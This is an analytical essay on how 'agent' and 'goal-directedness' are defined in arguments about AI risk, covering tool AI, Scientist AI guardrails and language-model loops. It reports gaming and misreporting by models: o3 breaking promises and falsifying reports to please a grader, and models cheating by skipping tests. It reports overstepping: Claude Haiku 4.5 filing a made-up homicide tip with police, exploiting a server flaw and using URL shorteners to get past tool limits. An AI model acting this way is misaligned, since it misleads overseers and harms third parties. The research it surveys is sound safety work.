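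In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which people mostly wanted systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That prediction now looks doubtful, because companies have since trained models extensively on coding tasks that take many steps. Another of her scenarios looks more plausible. An AI system makes strategic plans to keep Walmart profitable, but never tries anything as drastic as manipulating everybody's brains, because it is only behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable.

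### Coherence and the money pump

Coherence arguments seem to offer a mathematical reason to expect utility maximisers. A trader who starts with an apple might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and pay a penny each time to swap her fruit for one she prefers.

1. She pays a penny to swap the apple for a cherry.
2. She pays a penny to swap the cherry for a banana.
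3. She pays a penny to swap the banana for an apple.

She now has an apple again and is three pence poorer. After a hundred rounds she will have lost £3. This is called a money pump, and she can avoid it by not having circular preferences.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet this condition and a few others, we can describe the agent as maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Expected utility theory says an ideal agent should choose this way. Some people concluded that a highly capable AI system would not let anyone exploit it, so it would behave like a utility maximiser and therefore seek resources.

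Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. If we give a system one point for doing whatever it actually does in each situation, and none for doing anything else, it always gets the highest possible score. Even a robot that twitches at random maximises such a function, and it has no use for more resources. The fruit trader does too, if we suppose that she values going round in circles. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

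AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this conclusion. Dennett's lectern raised the same difficulty.

The argument is stronger if we also assume that a system cares about outcomes rather than its own sequence of actions. Circular trades then waste money that it could have used to get what it wants. Training can make this assumption true. If engineers score a program by the results it achieves, training will tend to remove habits that waste time and resources, including going round in circles. But this is a claim about how engineers train AI, which no theorem about preferences could establish.

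*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a version of this view against Shah. A concept that fits every behaviour cannot show that AI is dangerous, but inconsistency may still create pressure to become more consistent. It is unclear how strong that pressure is. In a later essay, Grace describes a creature that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still run in a circle, so the change has not fixed the inconsistency.

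Critics also question the theorem's assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or values them equally. A person might be unable to compare a career as a good writer with one as a good lawyer. She can avoid exploitation without ranking the two, by never giving up her present career for one that isn't clearly better. A commenter in the online discussion *there are no coherence theorems* replies that completeness is a reasonable assumption and that the theorems are real theorems about a certain kind of coherence. Both sides can be right, since a theorem can be true without applying to AI systems that do not meet its conditions.

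Another way to avoid Shah's objection is to restrict which utility functions count. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes that a system is goal-directed if its behaviour is close to the best possible for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. Shah's function rewards the system at every step, so it would not qualify. Xu and Rivera tested the idea in very simple simulated environments. The restriction makes the definition informative, but someone still has to decide how sparse a reward function must be.

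### Replacing "agent" with named properties

Joseph Carlsmith avoids much of this trouble by naming the properties that he thinks make AI dangerous. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), is about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
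- **Agentic planning:** the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if the system gained or kept various forms of power over people and the world.

The chess program plans, but it has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world contains only a chessboard. Carlsmith therefore doesn't need to decide whether the program is an agent to explain why it doesn't seek computing power.

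He then argues that people will have strong incentives to build systems with all three properties, and that it will be hard to ensure that these systems never seek power in unintended ways. Stating the argument in terms of these properties makes the shift in meaning that worried Grace easier to spot. Someone has to show that companies want AI that plans with an understanding of power, or that they will get it anyway, and not just that they want useful AI.

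One part of strategic awareness is easy to test. Carlsmith suggests that a strategically aware system would be roughly as good as people at answering questions about what would happen if it had more computing power or resisted being switched off. An examiner can put such questions to a language model. But Carlsmith also requires the system to use this knowledge when it makes plans, which is harder to check. A model might describe the effects of its own shutdown accurately but leave them out of its plan for repairing a program. An experimenter could test this by changing whether shutdown would interrupt the repair and seeing whether the plan changed.

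Agentic planning is harder to define. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a system can qualify without a literal planning algorithm, and human thought counts even though it probably isn't just such an algorithm. Carlsmith requires only that a system actually plans, or comes close enough that the difference doesn't affect predictions about it. We then don't have to find plans inside a neural network, but we again have to ask which predictions matter. A planning system and one with good habits may behave alike on ordinary coding tasks and differ only when they get an unusual opportunity to gain power. The argument is about those situations, and nobody can safely test all of them.

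Carlsmith also says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and he suspects that vague abstractions like this are one of the likelier ways his argument could mislead. His definitions are good enough to guide experiments, but we can't tell from them what test result should worry us.

### Measuring pursuit of an assigned goal

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, but they do not all mean the same thing by "goal". Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, mean the task that someone gives the model. They ask how fully the model uses its abilities on that task:

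goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choice) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − result of random choice)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by 10%. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the tallest two out of five averages 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres if it tries, but its towers average only 16. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measured less well and could average only 16 at its best would score 1 for the same towers.

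Everitt and colleagues tested the necessary skills separately to estimate what each model could do. For example, they asked a model only to estimate a block's height. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which are now well behind the best. They ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but its results still fell short of what it could have achieved. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something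 fairly stable about each model.

These scores are evidence about whether AI systems persist at what people ask them to do, but they are little evidence about whether a model has goals of its own. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. A model that scores badly might therefore be pursuing another goal effectively.

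*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests whether a model keeps pursuing an assigned goal when its surroundings change. The model coped well with changes that did not alter a task's difficulty, and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first, but harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals did affect it. Pursuing an intermediate goal is a modest form of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, although here the task required it.

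### Measuring pursuit of reward

A model may also learn a goal that nobody assigned. In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from an automated grader that scores the model's outputs. The model could learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior would look the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They train another copy on documents that reverse the two preferences. If each copy favors what the grader prefers in its own documents more than the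 other copy does, the model is following the grader more than the leadership.

The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because models can recognise a test when the preferences appear in the prompt. When a prompt presented GPT-5.5 with a conflict between a grader and users, the model treated it as a test and sided with the users.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It could then keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

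| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task, leadership to want honesty | Grader said to reward honesty, leadership to want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 percentage points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 percentage points |

The late version was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

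Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version followed the grader's preference more than the early one did, whether that preference conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks. The two versions differed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later version had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

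To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader. The explanation is plausible, but the exception is a reason to trust changes in score between versions more than a single score.

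In this experiment, a goal is something the model's behaviour depends on. When the experimenters change the model's beliefs about what will earn approval, its behaviour changes. Kenton and colleagues' test is similar, but it changes the actual effects of the behaviour rather than the model's beliefs about them. The results support the premise that suitable goals are hard to instil, since training strengthened a goal that the developers did not want.

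These results are much weaker evidence that AI will seek resources or resist shutdown. The method does not distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. The second model would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it. Højmark and colleagues also think a model may seek reward in some situations but not others, and the tests involved short tasks, not plans lasting months.

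### Behaviour without agency

Some people think the definition of "agent" hardly matters, because the harm comes from what AI systems do. If a program empties someone's bank account, that person loses the money whether or not the program is an agent.

Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* defines an adversarial system in a way that fits this view. One system is adversarial to another if it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on the other system acting against its own considered goals. An example is a video recommender whose score rises when a user watches for hours instead of sleeping. The recommender can meet this definition without having information about the user's goals, and without its developers intending any harm.

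This kind of harm does not depend on the first premise of the argument for catastrophe, because a recommender can contribute to addiction without planning for the distant future or understanding its own shutdown. Crook still considers agency relevant. He rates systems on eight properties, and the recommender scores highly on goal-directedness but poorly on having a body and reflecting on its goals. People tend to recognise agents by their bodies and self-propelled movement, so they may not notice that the recommender pursues a goal effectively. On this account, the system's mix of properties helps explain why users don't protect themselves.

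Behaviour is enough to tell us whether a system has already caused harm. But the argument for catastrophe is a forecast, and two systems that have behaved identically so far may behave differently later. A coding model that cheats by skipping difficult tests may have learned only that trick, or it may cheat in whatever way it thinks will raise its score. The difference shows only when the trick stops working. Similarly, someone who had watched only the late o3 copy that believed its grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. They could not have learned from that record that the copy with the opposite belief broke its promise 87% of the time.

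## Whether a powerful AI can be built that is not an agent

If the danger comes from agents, one way to avoid it is to build powerful AI that is not an agent. People who propose this need a definition of agency more than people who warn about agents do, because they have to show that their system lacks agency, and they can't do that without knowing what counts as agency. Carlsmith, who warns about agents, could list three dangerous properties and leave open which other systems count as agents.

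The value of a promise to build a powerful AI that is not an agent also depends on how "agent" is defined. If anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them is an agent, as in Russell and Norvig's textbook, nobody can keep the promise, because even a thermostat would count as an agent. If an agent must have beliefs and desires of its own, an engineer could arguably keep the promise and still build a program that empties bank accounts.

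### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI, while helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute took for granted that such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky calls this kind of software a tool, as distinct from an agent.

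| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data | The same |
| 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky thought that whenever software calculates the best action as a separate step, programmers could choose whether it then carries out that action, as an agent would, or displays it, as a tool would. He believed that most software keeps the calculation separate. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top answers with their scores instead. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, since it is instructed only to calculate and display.

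This distinction is easy to apply, but it makes safety depend entirely on the second step. The first step may search for plans as thoroughly as any agent does. Critics replied that the second step isn't simple. Suppose a program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. The full reasoning may be too long for anyone to check, so the program has to select what to display. If it selects whatever leaves users most satisfied, it is choosing its outputs for their effect on people. Critics also doubted that tools are the normal kind of software, since a car's software adjusts the fuel mixture without asking the driver.

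In reply to some other objections, Karnofsky argued that a tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it, and that a program that improves itself could stop after a fixed number of rounds and yield another tool. He accepted that someone might build an agent to gain power over rivals, but thought that such a person would also ignore theories about safe agents, so the remedy was security against reckless people.

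### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) limits an AI system's task rather than its power to act. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating text, designing machines and developing further services. A translation system might benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, but its task is only to translate the text it is given. Acquiring resources for the long term would waste effort, so instrumental convergence gives little reason to fear such a system.

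Drexler argues that optimising a system more strongly for a bounded task can make it less dangerous, though people often assume the opposite, because any ability the task doesn't require uses up computing power. Similarly, optimising a bus for carrying passengers will not make it fast enough to set a land speed record. The argument depends on developers taking into account the computing power that unneeded abilities use, and they may not if one general system is cheaper to build than a hundred specialised ones.

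Drexler argues that a collection of AI services need not amount to one agent, though he accepts that people can model a single service as an agent and will want some systems that plan and act. A client can get a plan from one service and use a rival service to find faults in it, whereas a client who relies on a single agent has no other system to consult. This works only if the services don't collude. Drexler thinks developers can prevent collusion by using many different systems that keep no memory of earlier problems, so that any one of them could expose a bad answer. He concedes that people could combine services into a single powerful agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it.

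### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that explains the world and answers questions about it, which they call Scientist AI. They define agency by three properties, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent she is.
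- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for some outcomes in the world over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in order to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the danger. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to be intelligent but have no goals, and to do nothing except report probabilities.

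The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and can be stated briefly, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. If two theories fit the data about a new chemical equally well, but one takes 10 bits to state and the other takes 12, the shorter one gets four times as much weight.

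1. The shorter theory gets four times the weight of the longer one, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2.
2. The shorter theory implies a 1% chance that releasing the chemical will cause serious harm, and the longer one implies a 60% chance.
3. The system's answer is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128, or about 13%.

A system that relied only on the best theory would have answered 1%. Bengio and colleagues want to use the averaged answer as a guardrail on other AI systems. The guardrail would block any proposed action whose estimated chance of harm was above a limit that people had set.

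They also want to avoid training the system to imitate people, since it might learn their goals and lies along with their knowledge. An ordinary language model learns to predict what someone would write next. Scientist AI would treat the fact that someone wrote a sentence as evidence, and separately estimate whether the sentence is true.

In 2025 most of this was still a plan. Researchers had tried the training methods only on short theories in particular fields, and Bengio and colleagues said nobody had yet shown how to scale them up. In the short term, they planned to fine-tune an existing language model to act as a guardrail, which would give weaker assurances of safety.

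Their definition of goal-directedness is strict. A program that estimates the probability of two diseases has no preference between them, but it gains one if engineers make one disease count twice as much as the other. By that standard the guardrail has a preference too, because someone chose its limit. It is also intelligent and can act by blocking things, so it has all three properties to some degree, and "non-agentic" describes it only loosely. It is still far from the agents that worry people, and its safety comes from how little it can do. It can only allow or block an action, and it does not look for other ways to prevent harm.

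Bengio and colleagues also consider whether a theory could both fit the data and contain a hidden agenda. They answer that the agenda would make the theory longer, and that ten extra bits would make it 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable. This is a good argument about theories, but it is weaker about the neural network that approximates them, because the network's errors need not correspond to any theory. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network with limited computing power would make worse predictions if it used some of that power for plotting, but they also call for more research.

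### The pressure to turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools for two reasons, one of which is economic. People who ask for directions would rather not drive at all. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

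The other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A program that can choose which data to study next, or how long to work on a problem, often learns more from the same effort. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do whatever a tool can do. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, and it doesn't show how large any advantage is.

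Much of the evidence for this second reason depends on using "action" broadly. Gwern says a neural network acts when it concentrates on some parts of its input and ignores others. A translation system does this without affecting anything except the translation, so a tool in Karnofsky's sense can do it too. Choosing experiments is closer to acting in the world, but Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most and leave people to decide whether to run it. So a system may be able to have the kind of agency that makes it clever without the kind that makes it dangerous.

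That reply does not answer the economic argument, because waiting for people is slow. Drexler gives a partial answer. He accepts that speed may lead people to hand over tactical control in trading and on the battlefield, but argues that they have less reason to give up control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is less hurry, and they can evaluate the advice they get. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to favour agents and look to regulation and international coordination as well as to better designs.

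In *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction*, an online discussion about 11 years after Karnofsky's essay, one participant concluded that AI was not heading towards tools by default and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building agents. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, and noted that single systems had become useful for many more things than supporters of tool AI would have predicted. The first view has held up well, since Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as focused on building general-purpose agents. The breadth of single systems also counts against Drexler's picture of many specialised services.

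### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that only answers questions still affects the world when people act on its answers. Suppose an AI publishes forecasts about whether a bank will fail. If it gives a 5% chance, few customers withdraw their money, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it gives a 90% chance, customers rush to withdraw, and the chance rises to 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate. A system trained only to be accurate could give either, so whatever inclined it towards one of them would affect whether the bank failed. A system rewarded for accuracy over many years might do better by giving answers that made the world easier to predict.

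Bengio and colleagues deal with the long-term problem by training on a fixed set of data, so that the system gets no credit for anything that happens after it answers. In the bank example, they would ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast. That question has one correct answer, so the system has no choice to make. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer would fit. They want the guardrail to reject such questions.

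A system that answers only the hypothetical question is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would give the same answer if publishing that answer had different effects.

But the hypothetical answer can be less useful. A forecast that a road will be clear if nobody sees the forecast may send a thousand drivers onto that road. Gwern points out that navigation apps already change the traffic they predict. Asking what will happen after publication brings back the original problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer would do harm. The copy could withhold the bank forecast but not alter it, which removes most of its influence. A little would remain, because customers who are used to seeing a forecast might take its absence as bad news.

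### A loop around a language model

Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and reporting the result. Programmers already do much the same with language models. Suppose the payment page of an online shop has stopped working. Someone describes the problem to a language model, which outputs a few likely causes and a command to try, and then stops. Alternatively, a short program can run the same model in a loop:

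1. The program sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model outputs a next step, such as reading the error log.
3. The program carries out the step and adds the result to the record.
4. The program goes back to the start, unless the model has output that the job is done.

The model is the same in both cases. The loop adds what the model lacked under Bengio and colleagues' definition. The tools provide affordances, the instructions provide a goal, and the record preserves the goal and the situation from one step to the next. The agent is then the whole arrangement of model, program, record and tools. This arrangement is also an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because what it does now affects what it senses later.

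The change is more gradual under Kenton and colleagues' test. Even a model that answers once can allow for a broken command if the user mentions it. In the loop, the model can discover the fault from an error message and try something else.

Running in a loop is not enough to make a system an agent. A language model uses a loop even to write a single answer, producing one piece of text, adding it to its input and then producing the next. It can draft a plan this way, find a mistake and revise it. But nothing from outside enters that loop, so the model gets no information about the effects of its outputs.

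Agency does not begin with automatic tools either. Suppose the shop's owner copies each command the model suggests into her computer and pastes the result back. Information follows the same path as in the automatic loop, except that it now passes through her. She controls what happens if she reads the commands and refuses some, but if she approves everything unread, the arrangement behaves just as the automatic loop would, and calling the model a tool means only that she pressed the keys. The economic pressure that Gwern describes is a pressure to skip her checks. If the model takes ten seconds over each step and she takes thirty to check it, skipping the checks makes the work four times as fast.

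There is probably no single point at which an arrangement built around a model becomes an agent. A description is more informative if it states how many steps the arrangement takes between checks, what its tools can change, how long it keeps its record and whether it receives the results of what it does. A developer can therefore promise only that a particular arrangement is not an agent. The promise can't extend to the model itself, because anyone with access to the model can write a loop that runs it repeatedly.

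Bengio and colleagues would use a guardrail to refuse dangerous requests, and they require it to be at least as capable as the system it guards. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements. A guardrail that judges each answer separately may also allow a dangerous series of steps that each look harmless. To catch the series, it would need a record of earlier answers, which would give it some of the lasting memory that Scientist AI is designed to lack.

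### Holding the parts of agency apart

The loop assembles an agent from separate parts, and some researchers think this is a good way to understand agency in general. They divide agency into four components: goals, implementation capacity (the ability to act), situational awareness (knowledge of the relevant circumstances) and planning capacity. Someone making tea wants the tea, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and works out that she should go downstairs and switch it on. One person usually has all four, but people also divide them among themselves, as the table shows.

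| Arrangement | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coach advises a client who describes her problem | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| A doctor runs tests and prescribes treatment at home | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| A doctor follows the wishes of a patient in a coma | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| A language model runs in a loop with tools | User | Model and record | Model | Tools |

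Tool AI resembles the cases in the first two rows, where whoever makes the plan neither chooses the goal nor carries out the plan. This arrangement is safe only if the planner has no relevant goals of its own. People can plan for a goal they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. But human advisers also have ulterior motives, which is why professions have rules about conflicts of interest.

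It may be hard to train a strong general planner without also giving it goals. Højmark and colleagues' experiments support this worry, because further training made o3 more sensitive to what it believed a grader would reward, an effect its developers had not wanted. A bias in planning is less worrying than a goal. For example, an adviser who never suggests breaking the law rules out some plans but does not steer the client towards any particular outcome.

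An experimenter could test an AI planner for ulterior motives by asking it for plans with opposite aims, such as keeping the present AI system in use and replacing it with a competitor's. A planner with no stake in either outcome should do both equally well. If one plan were much worse, the planner might have a preference, or it might have had less practice at that kind of task. Equally good plans would be reassuring only if the planner could not tell that it was being tested.

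### The immune system as a model for AI

Fruit of Preterition's blog post *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer* offers the immune system as an example of strong optimisation with "no discernible volition". The author compares it to a thermostat, admits to knowing little immunology, and draws no lesson for AI safety.

The example does support the modest conclusion that reaching a difficult target doesn't require a will, since germinal centres improve antibodies without planning. Drexler makes a similar point about economies and ecosystems, which tend to accumulate resources and preserve themselves. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", the word for a plant's turning towards light, and denies that they amount to a will.

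We can learn less from this about a general-purpose AI. A germinal centre searches only among antibodies, and that narrowness may be why it does nothing like scheming. Karnofsky, like Bengio and colleagues, wants systems that can answer questions on almost any subject, including how to gain power.

Fruit of Preterition also suggests how the immune system holds off microbes that evolve much faster than people do. The genome specifies the immune system only once, but the immune system can devote whole organs to fighting microbes, each of which is a single cell. The claim about the genome is only half right, since B cells rewrite their own antibody genes during an infection. The claim about organs might encourage someone designing a guardrail, because it suggests that a defender with more resources can restrain a more adaptable opponent. But microbes are much simpler than the body they invade,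 and an AI system may be as complex as its guardrail. Cancers are a closer comparison. Some survive by exploiting the mechanisms that stop the immune system from attacking the body's own cells, much as users get past a language model's safeguards by wording a request in an unexpected way.

Autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes show that a system can do great harm without a will. A doctor can suppress an immune attack with drugs more easily because the cells will not foresee the treatment or pretend to have stopped. Lacking a will makes a harmful system easier to correct once someone notices the harm, but no less likely to start doing harm. If a hospital's guardrail mistook a life-saving dose for a dangerous one, it would block the dose every time a doctor ordered it, until someone found the error.

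## What counts as an agent or an action in AI tests, rules and incident reports

A hospital that buys an "AI agent" may get a program that answers patients' questions, or one that also changes their prescriptions. These need very different tests, but the hospital can't tell from the name which it has bought. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that researchers have the same problem. Bent compares two papers from one AI conference. The agents in one are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other are programs that learn tasks such as playing hide and seek through reinforcement.

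### What benchmarks admit

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. According to Bent, several benchmarks for agents test supposed components of agency without defining an agent, so each reflects whatever its creators assumed about agency. This makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks need only a single web search. A system that can't plan at all could score 70%, and someone who thinks agents must plan would wrongly conclude from that score that it was a fairly good agent.

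Companies also define agents differently. Anthropic's definition, which Bent quotes, requires the language model to direct its own process and its use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a model decide an application's "control flow", meaning which step runs next. A program that uses a model once, to sort customers' emails into complaints and orders, seems to meet LangChain's definition but not Anthropic's.

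Bent wants to keep the word but set three minimum requirements:

1. The system changes its environment in lasting ways that someone can observe or measure.
2. It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and the goals adapt to the environment.
3. It keeps track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

If a system passes, researchers would grade it on five dimensions: how it interacts with its environment, how it learns, how autonomous it is, how complex its goals are and how coherently it behaves over time. Bent calls the result "agenticness", to avoid the moral and social associations of "agency". Benchmark creators could then state which of these dimensions their tasks measure.

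The minimum requirements are hard to apply. Bent's example of the simplest kind of interaction is a factory robot that follows set routines, but such a robot doesn't plan, so it should already have failed the requirements. Basic chatbots fail because they only turn inputs into outputs, yet a chatbot that talks a woman into changing her will has had a lasting effect that anyone can check. Bent could reply that the woman, not the chatbot, changed the will, but then we need to know who acted before we can apply the definition.

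### A narrower definition from computer science

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) divides an agent into four parts: a goal, a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, an interface for observing and acting, and a "policy generator" that works out what to do while the system is running. The policy generator matters most. A Kubernetes operator, software that keeps a group of computers in a state an engineer has specified, can run for months without help, but Foster does not count it as an agent because engineers wrote its policy in advance.

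Foster acknowledges that planning software is not new. A quarter of a century ago, a program called the Remote Agent made plans for a spacecraft and adapted them to changing conditions. But engineers have to describe beforehand what each action will do for that kind of planner to work. Foster's agents can work without a complete description, for example by finding out what an unfamiliar tool does while using it.

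The table compares the two definitions. Bent and Foster give some of these verdicts themselves, and the rest follow from what they require.

| System | Bent | Foster |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that answers each question separately | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Factory robot that repeats a fixed routine | Unclear | Not an agent |
| Spacecraft planner that relies on engineers' description of each action | Probably an agent | Probably not an agent |
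| Language model in a loop, with tools and a lasting record | Agent | Agent |

Foster's definition is narrower because it is meant to pick out systems whose plans nobody can inspect in advance. If a system takes ten steps and can use any of 20 tools at each one, there are about 10 trillion (20¹⁰) possible sequences, so testers can only sample what the policy generator produces. The difference between fixed and generated policies is not sharp, and Foster treats it as a continuum. A program that has finished learning hide and seek follows a policy that existed before the game began, but that policy is spread through a neural network and is very hard to read.

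Foster also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has the authority to do. A program with its owner's passwords can delete her database without her permission. The idea of authority is close to the legal sense of "agent", a person who acts on someone else's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. Foster leaves authority out of the definition because it is a relationship between an agent and the person it works for, not part of the agent's internal state. Someone buying the system needs to know about both its abilities and its authority.

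### Procurement and levels of autonomy

*Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares how technology companies and consultancies define agents. It looks for seven features, including memory, planning and learning, and finds that autonomy is the only one every definition requires, though the companies disagree about what autonomy is. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a language model for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent.

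CSIS worries about defence agencies that ask vendors for "agentic capabilities" without specifying which ones. A vendor could meet the requirement with little more than a chatbot, or avoid scrutiny by describing a powerful system as a simple assistant. CSIS presents these as risks and doesn't report any purchases that went wrong, so it is hard to say how much harm the confusion has done.

It proposes that vendors describe each system's capabilities on a standard sheet, and that buyers ask where the system fits into their work, what it may start without approval, and who is responsible if it makes a mistake. The answers would determine how the system is tested. A system that acts with little supervision on critical equipment would face realistic scenarios and deliberate attempts to make it fail, while one that only gives advice would need less testing. The plan is sensible because nobody has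 to decide which systems are agents. But a vendor can't complete the description alone, since the buyer decides what needs approval, and the same planning program might give advice in one headquarters and issue orders in another.

Levels of autonomy can also mean two different things. IBM and Amazon Web Services arrange agents on a scale from those that follow strict rules to those that learn from their past actions, while CSIS's question about approval concerns how much a system does before a person checks it. A trading program with fixed rules is near the bottom of IBM's scale, but it may make thousands of trades unsupervised, which makes it very autonomous in the sense that matters for approval. A language model that invents a new plan for every task but waits for permission at each step is higher on IBM's scale and less autonomous in that sense. A single number for autonomy would not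 distinguish the risk that the trading program repeats a mistake very quickly from the risk that the language model proposes something nobody had thought to forbid.

### The false police tip

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it until late September.

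The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

In the broad sense of "action", the model acted when it sent the tip, because its output caused the submission. But the engineers who set up the test also helped cause it, so this sense doesn't single out the model. Kenton and colleagues' test also requires that the model would behave differently if its output had a different effect. An experimenter could tell one copy of the model that the form led to a practice page and another that it led to detectives. If both copies submitted the same tip, the effect on the police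 had made no difference to what the model did.

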